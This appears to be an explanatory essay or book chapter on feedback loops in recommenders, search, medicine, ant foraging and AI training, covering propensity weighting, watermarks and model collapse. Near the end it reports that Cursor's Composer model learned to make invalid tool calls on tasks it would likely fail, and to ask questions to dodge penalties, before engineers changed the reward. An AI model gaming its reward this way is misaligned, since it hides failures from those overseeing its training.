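The people who try the option that looks worse rarely benefit most from the result. Suppose the navigation app sends ten drivers a week down route B to time it. If B turns out to be five minutes slower, those drivers lose a combined 50 minutes. If it is five minutes faster, a thousand drivers can save a combined 83 hours every week from then on. Each driver loses little, and the app can spread the trials so that nobody gets many. In search and video, users get some poor items and established creators lose a few visits, while new creators and later users gain.

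In lending, a single trial loan can do lasting harm. Suppose a bank earns $500 on a loan that is repaid and loses $6,000 on a default. If one in five of the applicants it rejects would default, lending to them at random loses an average of $800 per loan. A hundred trial loans would cost the bank about $80,000 and leave about 20 people with debts they can't pay. Lending to applicants just below the bank's cutoff costs much less, with an average loss of $20 per loan if their risk of default is 8 per cent. But the bank learns little from these loans about applicants far below the cutoff, whom the model may have misjudged most badly.

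Random assignment is more restricted in medicine. Doctors may not withhold an effective treatment at random to keep a data set complete. Clinical trials do assign treatments at random, but normally with the patients' consent and only when experts don't know which treatment is better. An entrenched prediction can make the answer seem known when it isn't. In the ECMO example, a trial would seem to expose patients with no chance of survival to a risky therapy for no benefit. Giving a machine to a randomly chosen patient also makes it unavailable to someone with a better predicted chance of survival. A hospital that can't run such a trial may need records from other hospitals that used a different cutoff.

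## Measuring the system's own influence and subtracting it

Random trials delay drivers and cost banks money, so engineers have good reason to learn as much as they can from existing records. If they know how the system influenced a record, they can correct for that influence.

### Counting rare traces more heavily

Suppose the app with the stopwatch picks roads partly at random and every driver follows its advice. Route A takes 30 minutes in the rush hour and 20 at other times. Route B is always five minutes faster, at 25 and 15. Of 1,000 drivers, half travel in the rush hour. The app sends 90 per cent of the rush-hour drivers to B, but only 10 per cent of the others.

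The recorded trips then average 24 minutes on B and 21 on A. Every entry is correct, but A looks three minutes faster because most of the trips on B were during rush hour.

Inverse propensity weighting corrects this. If the app sent a driver down a road with probability p, the resulting trip counts 1/p times.

| Trips | Number | Minutes | Propensity | Each counts as | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
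| B, rush hour | 450 | 25 | 90% | 1.11 trips | 500 |
| B, other times | 50 | 15 | 10% | 10 trips | 500 |
| A, rush hour | 50 | 30 | 10% | 10 trips | 500 |
| A, other times | 450 | 20 | 90% | 1.11 trips | 500 |

The weighted averages are 20 minutes for B and 25 for A, which are the true averages for the whole day. The number of trips in each row would vary by chance, but the correction is right on average. A trip that takes v minutes enters the record with probability p and then adds v/p to the total, so its average contribution is p × v/p = v, whatever p is. Ensign and colleagues' filter for police records has the same effect, but it discards some finds instead of weighting them.

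Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Half of B's average depends on only 50 trips, so the 500 weighted trips are about as informative as 180 equally weighted ones. If the app sent only 1 per cent of drivers to B, there would be about ten trips, each counting 100 times. One flat tyre that turned a 20-minute trip into an hour would raise the estimate for B to 24 minutes.

The estimate also depends on how many drivers happen to get B. If 13 get it instead of ten, their weights add up to 1,300, and dividing the weighted total by the actual thousand drivers gives 26 minutes even if every trip took exactly 20. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) also tests a version that divides by the sum of the weights, which would give 20 here. This version is often steadier but adds a small bias.

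If the app never sends anyone to B, there are still no trips to B to weight. Statisticians use the term "positivity" for the requirement that every option has some chance of appearing.

### Clicks and ratings

A search engine can use the method without shuffling most of its results, because users supply the randomness by sometimes skipping the lower ones. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, split a click into two steps. The user first examines a result, with a probability that depends on its position, and then clicks if it looks relevant. A click at a position that users examine with probability p counts 1/p times.

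To estimate these probabilities, they swapped the top result with one from a randomly chosen lower place. Suppose 30 per cent of users click a result when it is in first place, but only 6 per cent click it when it is in fifth. Users are then a fifth as likely to examine fifth place as first, so a click there should count five times as much as one at the top. The engine needs to make these swaps in only a small share of searches.

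Joachims and colleagues first tested the method with simulated clicks on web pages that experts had already rated. When they ignored position, more clicks hardly improved the ranking, since more data reduces noise but not bias. With weighting, the ranking approached the quality of one trained on all the experts' ratings. The unweighted method did better when there were few clicks, but setting a lower limit on the propensities, which caps the weights, reduced its advantage.

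They then used the method in a live search engine for scientific articles, with data from a week of swaps and three weeks of ordinary clicks. To compare the weighted and unweighted rankings, they mixed results from both in one list and counted the clicks on each ranking's results. The weighted ranking got more clicks in 95 searches, fewer in 60 and the same number in 102.

Position can also change what users think of a result. If they trust the search engine, they may click the top result because it is at the top, which makes the click record distorted as well as incomplete. Joachims and colleagues mention that a more detailed model could include this trust bias.

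People often choose which items to rate, so nobody knows the propensities. Schnabel and colleagues used a Yahoo data set with over 300,000 ratings of songs that users had picked themselves. Some of those users had also rated ten randomly chosen songs each. Weighting reduced the mean squared error on the random songs from 1.89 to 0.99.

To estimate the propensities, Schnabel and colleagues set aside 5 per cent of the random ratings and compared them with the self-selected ones. If one-star ratings were five times as common among the random ratings, each one-star rating in the main data should count five times as much. The correction relied on a small amount of data from outside the loop. In a second experiment, on coat shopping, they estimated propensities from facts such as a customer's age and a coat's colour. The error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09, though the two data sets differ in many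 other ways.

Wrong propensity estimates produce wrong weights. If the true propensity is 1 per cent, an estimate of 0.1 per cent makes a trace count ten times as much as it should, while an overestimate can at worst make it count for almost nothing. Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating small propensities did little harm but underestimating them could do a lot.

Setting the propensities is still the method's weak point. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) calls it a major challenge and notes that many methods derive propensities from an item's popularity. But a song can be unpopular because few people came across it or because few people liked it, and these methods boost it either way. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) applies weighting to recommenders that learn from the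 order of a user's actions, where the logs may not show which items the user saw. A company that chooses items at random can avoid much of this guesswork by storing each item's propensity when it makes the choice.

### Recommenders that retrain repeatedly

Each new version of a recommender has different propensities, or probabilities of recommending each item. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) points out that past ratings affect the next recommendations only through the model's current estimates of users' tastes. The company has those estimates, so it can calculate how likely each recommendation was and weight the resulting rating accordingly.

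Ordinary weighting fails if a service never recommends the same film to the same person twice, because the propensity drops to zero after the first recommendation. In that case, Krauth and colleagues' method uses the earlier rating in place of the one the service can no longer collect.

Suppose there are 100 possible pairs of user and film, and the service recommends one pair per round. If the first pair had a 1 per cent chance of selection, their formula gives its rating a weight of 100 throughout. If the service favoured that pair with a 5 per cent chance, the weight starts at 20 and rises to 27 after ten rounds, 60 after fifty and 100 after all 100. By then the service has a rating for every pair, so there is no uneven exposure left to correct.

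In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the method reduced the mean squared error on randomly chosen ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, while an earlier correction reached 1.90. The method also made predictions more accurate in two other simulated services, but training on randomly chosen pairs usually worked better.

The correction made users' recommendations less alike in a simulation built from real film ratings, but more alike in one modelled on Chaney and colleagues' work. Training on random pairs also made them more alike in the second simulation, so the feedback loop was not the cause of the similarity there.

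An old rating can stand in for a new one only if the user's taste hasn't changed. Krauth and colleagues sketch an extension for changing tastes, but their main guarantee holds only if the effect of a recommendation stays the same over time.

### Finding β from three versions

Weighting cannot correct a record that the prediction itself has distorted. If a false alarm led doctors to withdraw treatment and the patient died, the record is still of a death, however much weight it gets. But where the prediction adds to the outcome, as in the video example, engineers can estimate the loop gain β and subtract the prediction's share. Hardt shows that three successive versions of the model are enough to do this.

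The versions in that example predicted watch times of 20, 18 and 16.4 minutes. The first change was −2 and the second −1.6, so

β = −1.6 / −2 = 0.8

stable part = 18 − 0.8 × 20 = 2 minutes

The ratio works because the video's quality contributes the same two minutes to each prediction, so subtracting one prediction from the next removes it and leaves only the effect of the previous change. The engineers can also calculate, without waiting, that the predictions will settle at 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 minutes. If they use a penalty δ, they have to multiply both the ratio and the stable part by 1 + δ. They can repeat the calculation for each video in case β varies.

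Suppose a holiday adds a minute to the watch time before the third version. That version predicts 3 + 0.8 × 18 = 17.4 minutes, so the changes are −2 and −0.6, and their ratio is 0.3. The engineers would conclude that the feedback is weak and that quality accounts for 12 minutes, when the true figure is now 3. If the holiday took a minute away instead, the ratio would be 1.3, and a converging loop would appear to be diverging. Hardt notes that when the environment changes too, the ratio no longer isolates β without further assumptions.

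A randomised test can separate the two. The engineers could pick half the videos at random and add five minutes to the predictions that determine their prominence. If those videos then gain four minutes of watch time relative to the others, β is 0.8. The holiday affects both halves equally, so its effect cancels out. However, the test would overstate β if the promoted videos took viewers from the rest.

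The three-version method is least useful once an error has become entrenched. Near the settling point, the changes between versions are so small that random noise can overwhelm them. The trip-counting app logs 800 trips on A week after week, so both changes are zero and their ratio is undefined. Engineers therefore get the best estimate soon after a large change in the model.

### Marking the system's own output

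Engineers can remove a model's own text from later training data if they can recognise it. A watermark, which is a statistical pattern hidden in the text, lets them do that. Translation systems learn from web pages that exist in two languages, and some of those pages contain the systems' own earlier translations. In 2011, Google researchers led by Ashish Venugopal proposed a watermark for machine translation.

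A translation system often has several versions of a sentence that are about equally good. It can mark its output by using a secret formula to turn each version into a random-looking string of ones and zeros, then favouring versions with more ones. If each string has 20 digits and the system picks whichever of two versions has more ones, the strings for marked sentences contain 11.3 ones on average, compared with 10 for ordinary sentences. This difference is too small to identify a single marked sentence. But the strings for a hundred marked sentences would contain about 1,125 ones in total, while those for a hundred ordinary sentences would very rarely contain more than 1,070.

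Google's SynthID uses a related idea to watermark text from its Gemini models by influencing the choice among likely next words. Heavy rewriting or translation can weaken the watermark, and a company may be unable to detect watermarks in text from a competitor's model.

A watermark also can't identify behaviour that a model only prompted. A trip on A looks the same in the log whether the driver followed the app or chose the road alone. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which crowd workers tagged 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid vaccination in New York, using a fixed list of themes. Of the tags that GPT-4 suggested, 40 per cent were chosen by a majority of workers who tagged without help. When other workers saw the suggestions, the share rose to between 81 and 87 per cent. A copied tag is identical to one that a worker picked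 independently, so it can't carry a watermark.

A record of who saw which suggestion isn't enough to tell which individual tags the suggestions changed, because people would have chosen many of the suggested tags anyway. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes separating medical decisions that doctors made without access to AI predictions. Those decisions are useful for comparison only if the patients are similar to those whose doctors had access.

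Another approach is to collect people's judgements before they see the model's answer. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this for texts in several languages, showing annotators the model's output only after their first judgement. The later comparison was still useful, because the model identified some cases that people had missed. But first judgements aren't fully independent if the annotators have already worked with the model for a long time. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people who had learned an AI's bias applied it before they saw its next answer.

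### Test scores from the same loop

Chaney and colleagues warned that tests on recorded choices favour systems similar to the one that influenced those choices. A model can even score well by reproducing the errors in the record.

Schroeder and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They scored GPT-4's tags by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the right tags and adds fewer wrong ones. The same GPT-4 tags scored 0.47 against the tags of people who had worked without help and 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

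Agreement between workers, a common check on the quality of labels, rose as well. All five workers chose 8 per cent of GPT-4's tags when they worked without help, but 38 per cent when the suggestions were already highlighted. The themes are partly a matter of opinion, so some of the suggestions may have been improvements, but the higher agreement couldn't show whether they were.

Missing records can even make the worse of two models look better. Schnabel and colleagues constructed a complete table of film ratings and then made two sets of predictions. One wrongly predicted five stars for some films that users would give one star, and the other wrongly predicted five stars for the same number of films that users would give four. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, respectively. They then revealed only about 5 per cent of the ratings, mostly high ones, because people rarely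 rate films they dislike. On the visible ratings the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked far better. Propensity weighting recovered the true figures.

Tests of long-term effects have the same problem. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) explains that recall, the share of relevant logged items that a new system finds, can't measure these effects because a different system generated the log. The paper also estimates the new system's performance with a learned model of users' reactions, but such a model can inherit gaps in its training data.

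In medicine, a higher score after deployment may mean that patients are doing better or worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out which it means in a simple setting, where a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one now treats only one of two groups.

| Patients the hospital now treats | Before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the better outlook | It treated everyone | Harm | Benefit |
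| Those with the better outlook | It treated no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at higher risk | It treated everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at higher risk | It treated no one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row is the easiest to follow. If a hospital starts treating high-risk patients and the treatment works, their outcomes become more like everyone else's, so the groups are harder to tell apart and the model's AUC falls.

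In some recent results, scores rise on a system's own data while performance elsewhere gets worse. *ECG-RSI* (2026) describes a system that trains a model to interpret recordings of the heart's electrical activity and uses the model's errors on a feedback set to choose what to teach it next. Over three rounds, the error on the feedback set fell from 39.6 to 21.3 per cent. The gain in a combined score on external tests shrank from 13.1 points in the first round to 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third. In the third round, results on three of the external data sets got worse.

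Scores can also be misleading because test questions have leaked into the training data, which can happen without a feedback loop. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that two recent models scored 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points lower on modified versions of familiar tasks than on the originals, and that some models could reproduce complete test questions and their answers. New questions can expose leakage, but new records from a feedback loop may repeat the old error.

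For a cleaner test, Krauth and colleagues chose user-item pairs at random and barred the recommender from showing those items to those users during the simulation. The simulation could supply the missing ratings itself. On a real platform, someone has to ask users for them, as in the Yahoo data, for which 5,400 users each rated ten random songs.

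## Marks that depend on the result

Propensity weights and watermarks help engineers deal with traces that people have already left. Engineers can also change what leaves a trace. The trip-counting app records that drivers followed the advice, but not whether the advice was good. Similarly, an ant that lays scent on its way out marks its path before it knows whether there is food at the end, while an ant that waits until it has found food marks only a path that led to some.

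### Marking on the way out

Kious and colleagues analysed the first kind of mark. In their model, ants walk one after another from a nest to a food source across a network of links. At each junction, an ant picks one of the adjoining links, possibly the one it just crossed, with a probability proportional to the number of marks on it. Once the ant reaches the food, every link it crossed gains one mark.

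Suppose one path to the food has two links and the other has three. Let α be the long-run share of ants that cross the first link of the short path, and β the share that cross the first link of the long one. (This α is not the strength of the stable signal, and this β is not the loop gain.) Kious and colleagues prove that shares of α² and β³ cross the last links, and that

α² + β³ = 1

α² × (1 − α) = β³ × (1 − β)

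The first equation holds because every ant arrives by one path or the other. The only solution between 0 and 1 is α = 0.901 and β = 0.573, which gives these shares of ants crossing each link:

| Path | First link | Second link | Third link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 81% | – |
| Long | 57% | 33% | 19% |

So the colony always ends up with 81 per cent of the ants arriving by the short path and 19 per cent by the long one. Unlike in the Pólya urn, early luck doesn't affect the final split, but the 19 per cent doesn't shrink as more ants follow.

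Ants that turn back keep the long path attractive because they still mark its first link. More than half of the ants step onto the path at some point, but only a third of those reach the food that way. The marks left by the rest draw later ants onto it.

Outward marking does work in some networks. If a single link joins the nest to the food and the other routes contain no loops before they reach the food, nearly all ants end up using only the direct link. Crossing that link always takes an ant to the food, so a mark left for trying it also records a success. A small change can prevent this. In one of the paper's examples, all the ants come to use the direct link to reach the food, but a third of them still cross each of two useless side links first.

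### Marking on the way back

In an earlier paper, *Finding geodesics on graphs using reinforcement learning* (Kious, Mailler and Schapira, 2020), the ants mark only on their return. Each ant retraces its route but leaves out the loops. If it tried the long path, turned back and then reached the food by the short one, it marks only the short path.

With two links against three, this is simple enough to work out. A wandering ant's chance of getting through by a path is proportional to the marks on each of its links, divided by the number of links. If the short path has a share x of the marks, the next ant therefore arrives by it with probability

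(x/2) / [x/2 + (1 − x)/3] = 3x / (2 + x)

This is 60 per cent when x is 50 per cent, and 14 per cent when x is 10 per cent. It is greater than x for every x between 0 and 100 per cent, so by the fixed-point rule for urns, the short path's share approaches 100 per cent.

Kious and colleagues prove that the ants find the shortest path in any network built by joining smaller ones end to end or side by side, and they conjecture that the same holds for every finite network. They could not prove it even for a diamond with a link across the middle, but they did prove it for that network under a slightly different rule, in which an ant marks the shortest route among all the links it has crossed.

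The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes. Suppose the two paths have 1,000 marks between them, with only 100 of them on the short one. Ignoring chance, it takes about 145,000 more ants for the short path to reach half the marks, because each new mark counts for less as the total grows. If 1 per cent of all scent evaporated with each ant, about 730 ants would be enough, and the chance of the short path dying out first would be less than one in a thousand. Evaporation helps here because the new marks favour the better path.

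The result also requires ants to respond in proportion to the marks, and Kious and colleagues point out that their conjecture fails otherwise. If ants respond to the square of the marks, as in Deneubourg's choice function with n = 2, the colony tends to settle on the short path only if that path already has more than 40 per cent of the marks. Below that, it tends to settle on the long path, although every mark there records a successful trip. With a weaker response (n = ½), the share of arrivals by the short path settles at 69 per cent.

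In this model, the short path gains its advantage because fewer ants turn back on it. Something similar happens in the black garden ant. *Trails and U-turns in the selection of a path* (Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss, 1992) compared mathematical models with laboratory experiments in which colonies chose the shorter of two paths. It found that U-turns contributed much more to the choice than marking in both directions. The number of ants that turned back depended on the path's length and shape and on the strength of its trail. An ant that turns back early corrects the trail without leaving any special mark.

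### Warnings and memories

A return mark records only successful trips. A repellent scent could mark the failed ones for other ants, and biologists thought they had found such a scent in Pharaoh's ants. *Combining social and private information* (Freas, Buehlmann and Spetch, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers put paper from a branch that had led to no food on one side of a fork and neutral paper on the other. Of the ants that chose a branch, 71 per cent took the neutral side.

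The finding has not held up well. Troitino (2017), in *Feromônio 'No entry' em Monomorium pharaonis*, repeated the experiment with the same species, and 52 per cent of the ants took the neutral side, about what would be expected by chance. *The Bayesian superorganism* still treats the signal as established and cites simulations in which a repellent scent made foraging more robust and flexible. The simulations are a reason for engineers to try negative marks, whether or not Pharaoh's ants use them.

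Ants can also avoid a bad place because they remember it. Zanola, Czaczkes and Josens (2025), in *Toxic bait abandonment by an invasive ant is driven by aversive memories*, built bridges from an active trail of Argentine ants to sugar, poisoned sugar or nothing. Within hours, 80 per cent of the ants had abandoned the bridges to the poison. The researchers swapped the bridges, which should have moved any repellent mark along with them. They found no evidence of such a mark and concluded that the ants had formed memories of the site.

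According to Freas and colleagues, inexperienced ants rely heavily on scent, while experienced ants often follow such memories when the two conflict. After one visit to the food, at least 82 per cent of black garden ant foragers returned to the branch where they had fed, even if other ants' scent marked the opposite one. Other ants' traffic can't change such a memory, so it resembles the knowledge of the local drivers who ignore the navigation app.

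The trail is weak partly because it carries little information about the quality of the food. *The multi-dimensional nature of information drives prioritization of private over social information* reports that when researchers added this information, 75 per cent of ants followed the trail instead of their memory. According to Freas and colleagues, the researchers added it by putting a drop of sugar solution on the trail.

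But memory can also keep a colony at a poor food source. Experiments had shown that colonies stay with a poor source if they find it before a better one, and biologists usually blamed the scent trail. In *Private information alone can trigger trapping of ant colonies*, Czaczkes, Salmane and colleagues (2016) argue that the ants' own memories are enough to keep them there. An ant that has fed at the poor source correctly remembers finding food there, but it has no memory of the better source. Similarly, the app that times its trips has no times for route B if nobody drives it.

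### A simulated colony with false trails

A few misleading marks can do a lot of damage if other ants can't tell them from accurate ones. Aswale, López and colleagues (2022), in *Hacking the Colony*, simulated 1,024 ants, some of which laid food scent without having found food. When 32 ants laid false scent, the others collected an average of 0.14 pieces of food each, compared with 21.74 in an undisturbed colony. If the false scent never evaporated, four such ants cut the harvest to 5 per cent of normal. The researchers describe this as an attack, but note that malfunctioning robots could cause the same damage by accident.

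As a defence, they gave the honest ants a second scent as a warning. An ant looking for food lays this scent all the time, and the warning gets stronger the longer the ant has followed a food trail without finding food. Other ants ignore the food scent wherever the warning is stronger.

With the best settings, the 32 misleading ants no longer trapped the colony. The other ants collected an average of more than eight pieces of food each, still less than half the normal harvest, and over 96 per cent of them found some. With poor settings, the ants also distrusted good trails and collected between one and five pieces each.

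The warning scent failed when half the colony was misleading the rest and the false scent never evaporated. The warning scent did evaporate, so it could never build up enough to cover the false trail. Engineers could create the same imbalance if they deleted complaints after a month but kept clicks for years.

### Accepted code

When a programmer accepts a suggestion from a code editor, the acceptance is an outward mark, because it usually comes before anyone has run the code. In their account of training Cursor's completion model, Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns an average of

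0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the highest reward on average by showing only suggestions with more than a 25 per cent chance of being accepted. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of work. The drop was mainly in suggestions they would have rejected. That makes the editor less distracting, but it isn't evidence that the accepted code was better.

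Rewarding acceptance can favour the worse of two suggestions. Suppose programmers accept a plausible but faulty suggestion 60 per cent of the time and later keep a fifth of those they accept. They accept a less obvious but correct suggestion 40 per cent of the time and keep four fifths. Under the formula above, the faulty suggestion earns 0.35 and the correct one 0.15. If the reward depended on keeping the code, p would be 12 per cent for the faulty suggestion and 32 per cent for the correct one, and the rewards would be −0.13 and 0.07.

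Programmers can accept far more code than they keep. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, analysed public records of programmers doing short laboratory tasks. Of the accepted completions they traced, 13.7 per cent were still intact at the end of the task, and programmers had discarded 62.2 per cent. Davalos and Zhang also cite field data in which programmers removed AI completions in 31 per cent of 53,600 recorded work histories. The laboratory and field figures measure different things, but both suggest that programmers often accept code provisionally.

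Acceptance also depends on who sees the suggestion. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) finds that accepted suggestions tend to go to developers and projects that have accepted more in the past. A mediocre suggestion can get many accepts if the editor mostly shows it to developers who accept nearly everything. Comparing suggestions shown to the same developers would remove some of this distortion.

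### Code that stays

An alternative is to reward code that is still in the codebase later. Cursor has moved in this direction with Composer, its model for whole programming tasks. Jackson and colleagues report a Composer test in which the share of edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. Both measures are closer to return marks than accepts are.

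Persistence is a good sign only if somebody would have removed bad work. In the study where programmers discarded most completions, Davalos and Zhang also found that 92.8 per cent of AI-written characters survived in stories and essays. Faulty code often fails when somebody runs it, but a dull sentence can stay without causing an error. Davalos and Zhang suggest this as one explanation, but note that the two groups also involved different people, different tasks and suggestions of different lengths.

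A change to generated code does not always mean that the original was bad. In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026), participants changed 74 per cent of the generated code after adding it to their projects. Some changes fix a fault, while others extend code that works. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites a study by Sawada and colleagues in which developers most often modified AI-generated files to add features, but human-written files to fix bugs. Rewarding a model for unchanged lines would lower its score for code that was useful enough to build on.

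Rahman and colleagues followed 854,139 lines of code in 215 open-source projects to find out how much such verdicts depend on the method. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, survived longer than human code under almost every method, though the size of the difference varied. For Devin, which works by itself, 15 of 22 analyses found that developers modified its code sooner than human code when every line was treated as independent, but only three did after accounting for how lines in the same project often change together.

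The reasons for the changes were also hard to classify. Simple keyword rules suggested that people changed Devin's code for different reasons than they changed human-written code, but language models and human readers did not confirm this. A company that trains a model by rewarding code that survives must also decide what counts as a change and why it happened, and the model will learn from any mistakes in those decisions.

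### Successes per attempt

Adding up successes still favours whatever people see most. Suppose users of a help site click one article 900 times and it solves the problem 10 per cent of the time, while they click another 100 times and it solves the problem 80 per cent of the time. The first article leads by 90 to 80 in problems solved. Only the number of problems solved per click shows that the second is much better.

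The return-marking ants add up successes too, which is why a colony with an old trail takes so long to change paths. An ant can't tell from the scent how many others tried a path and failed. A company can also store failed attempts, so it can calculate a success rate and correct the ranking at once, if each article has had enough readers.

If failures are missing from the record, the success rate is wrong and a model can learn to fail in ways that aren't recorded. Cursor's model Composer sometimes calls other programs, for example to read a file. Cursor's engineers at first discarded every training example in which such a call was invalid. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures didn't count against it. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

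The rewards for editing had a second gap. Composer could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking the user a question instead of writing code. A question is sometimes the right response, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking, and the editing rate would have fallen sharply without intervention. The engineers noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

### Late results and silent users

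Accepts arrive within seconds, but the result of a code change may not be clear for weeks. If Cursor releases a version of Composer every five hours and waits 30 days to see whether an edit lasts, 144 newer versions will have come out by then. The training method that Jackson and colleagues describe for the completion model requires data from the version being updated, but a late result comes from a version that was replaced long ago. Propensity weights can correct for the difference between the two versions, but they become less reliable as that difference grows.

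Ants that eat slow poison face a similar delay. *Ants evade harmful food by active abandonment* notes that the harm may begin well after the meal, so the ants must somehow connect the two. In Zanola and colleagues' laboratory tests, poisoned ants moved 29 per cent less after three hours, and the researchers think feeling ill links the poison to the place. For a software company, the equivalent is a record of which suggestion each later bug came from.

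Many results never arrive, because most users who get a bad answer leave. Engineers have to decide how to interpret a lack of response. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system modelled on Cursor's, which records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes another edit first. The system therefore records a rejection even when a user spends eleven seconds reading a good suggestion. The time limit works like the simulated ants' patience, and a badly chosen limit trains the model to avoid good suggestions.

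Counting silence as success causes the opposite error. Suppose one answer is wrong 30 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, and 2 per cent of the people who get a wrong answer complain. The recorded success rates are 99.4 and 99.8 per cent. The order is right, but both answers look almost perfect. If the second answer goes mostly to experts, and its users complain about 8 per cent of its failures, its recorded success rate falls to 99.2 per cent and the better answer looks worse. Asking a random sample of users whether the answer worked would avoid this, if most of them replied.

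Even a complete and timely result can depend on the advice it is used to judge. A hospital that withholds treatment after a poor prognosis may accurately record a death that the prognosis helped cause, and a chatbot that flatters its users can earn sincere thanks. In software, other programmers may build on an accepted suggestion until replacing it would be too much work, so it survives even if a better design was available at the start. The reviewer may not be independent either. Rahman and colleagues found that people made most of the later changes to AI-written code, but when an AI agent made one, it was almost always the same agent that had written the code.

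## How much independent data is needed, and when

An agent that reviews its own code will probably repeat its misjudgements, but an independent review takes time and money, as do timed trips, ratings of random songs and clinical trials. How much independent data a system needs depends on whether engineers mix it with the system's own traces or keep it separate. In some systems, how early the data arrives also matters.

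### A limit on accumulated bias

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far a bias can grow when people label some of the training data and a model labels the rest. In their example, some people tag their online photos by hand and others let a model do it. The bias could be how often the tags call female doctors nurses. Each round adds m photos that people tagged and k that the model tagged, and engineers train the next version on all the tags collected so far.

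Suppose each round of training adds at most δ to the bias already in the data. Taori and Hashimoto prove that, on average over many runs, the model's bias never differs from that of the human labels by more than

(m + k)/m × δ

With 20 human labels and 80 model labels per round, the factor is 100/20, or 5. If δ is 2 percentage points, the bias grows by at most 10 points, no matter how many rounds follow.

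To see where the 5 comes from, let b be the extra bias in the training data. The model's extra bias is then b + δ. The model supplies four fifths of the new labels, so the data stops getting worse when b = 0.8 × (b + δ). Solving this gives b = 4δ, so the model's extra bias is 5δ. If people supplied only one label in a hundred, the limit would be 200 points, which is too high to have any effect.

The bound requires what Taori and Hashimoto call uniform faithfulness, which means that the bias in the model's output stays within δ of the bias in its training data, whatever labels the photos have. The error δ must also not grow with the data set, and people must keep posting the same kinds of photos.

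A model that always gives the most likely answer can easily violate this. Suppose some photos of women in hospitals don't show whether the women are doctors or nurses, and two thirds of the human tags say "nurse". A classifier that maximises its accuracy tags all of these photos "nurse", so δ is 33 points. If it adds as many tagged photos as the data set already holds, the share tagged "nurse" rises from 67 to 83 per cent. A model that picks "nurse" at random two thirds of the time keeps the share at 67 per cent, but it is right only 56 per cent of the time instead of 67.

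In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, an image classifier stayed stable, while a model that described who was doing what in a picture quickly became more biased about gender. Language models grew more toxic and repetitive, but they were much more stable when they sampled their words than when they searched for the most probable text. Overfitting, which engineers normally try to avoid, made the models that searched more stable, because an overfitted model reproduces the mix of its training data.

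The bound treats the human labels as the standard. If people already call too many doctors nurses, that error remains.

### How fast the fresh share may shrink

Concern about such loops grew after Shumailov and colleagues published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* in *Nature* in 2024. Researchers have since studied how much real data is needed to prevent such a collapse.

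When each model perfectly fits a mixture of fresh human text and the previous model's output, each round multiplies the inherited error by one minus the fresh share. Hardt proves that the error disappears in the long run if the fresh shares add up to infinity, or if a single round uses only fresh text. Otherwise, some of it remains forever. The fresh share can shrink toward zero, then, as long as it shrinks slowly enough.

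| Fresh share in successive rounds | Sum of the shares | Error left after 9 rounds | After 99 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | Infinite | 10% | 1% | None |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 0.64 | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |

In the first row, the remaining error is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on. Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, so the error shrinks towards zero. In the second row, the shares shrink so quickly that even endless retraining removes only half of the error.

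A pool that keeps all old data needs more fresh text, because the correction depends on the fresh text's share of the whole pool. Suppose the original pool and every later batch are the same size. If fresh text makes up 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of the first three batches, it adds only 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 of the pool at each step. This schedule, which removes the whole error from a mixture, therefore leaves half of it in a pool.

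Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove the corresponding condition for a simple pooled case with limited samples, in which each model estimates the centre and spread of a bell curve. Their models treat real and generated data alike, as a company must if it can't tell them apart. Any fixed share of real data is enough for eventual recovery, but recovery slows once more than half of each batch is generated. Hardt's result suggests why. In a pool, an inherited error after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−s), where s is the share of real data in each batch, while ordinary sampling error falls as t^(−1/2). When s is below one half, the inherited error disappears more slowly than the sampling error.

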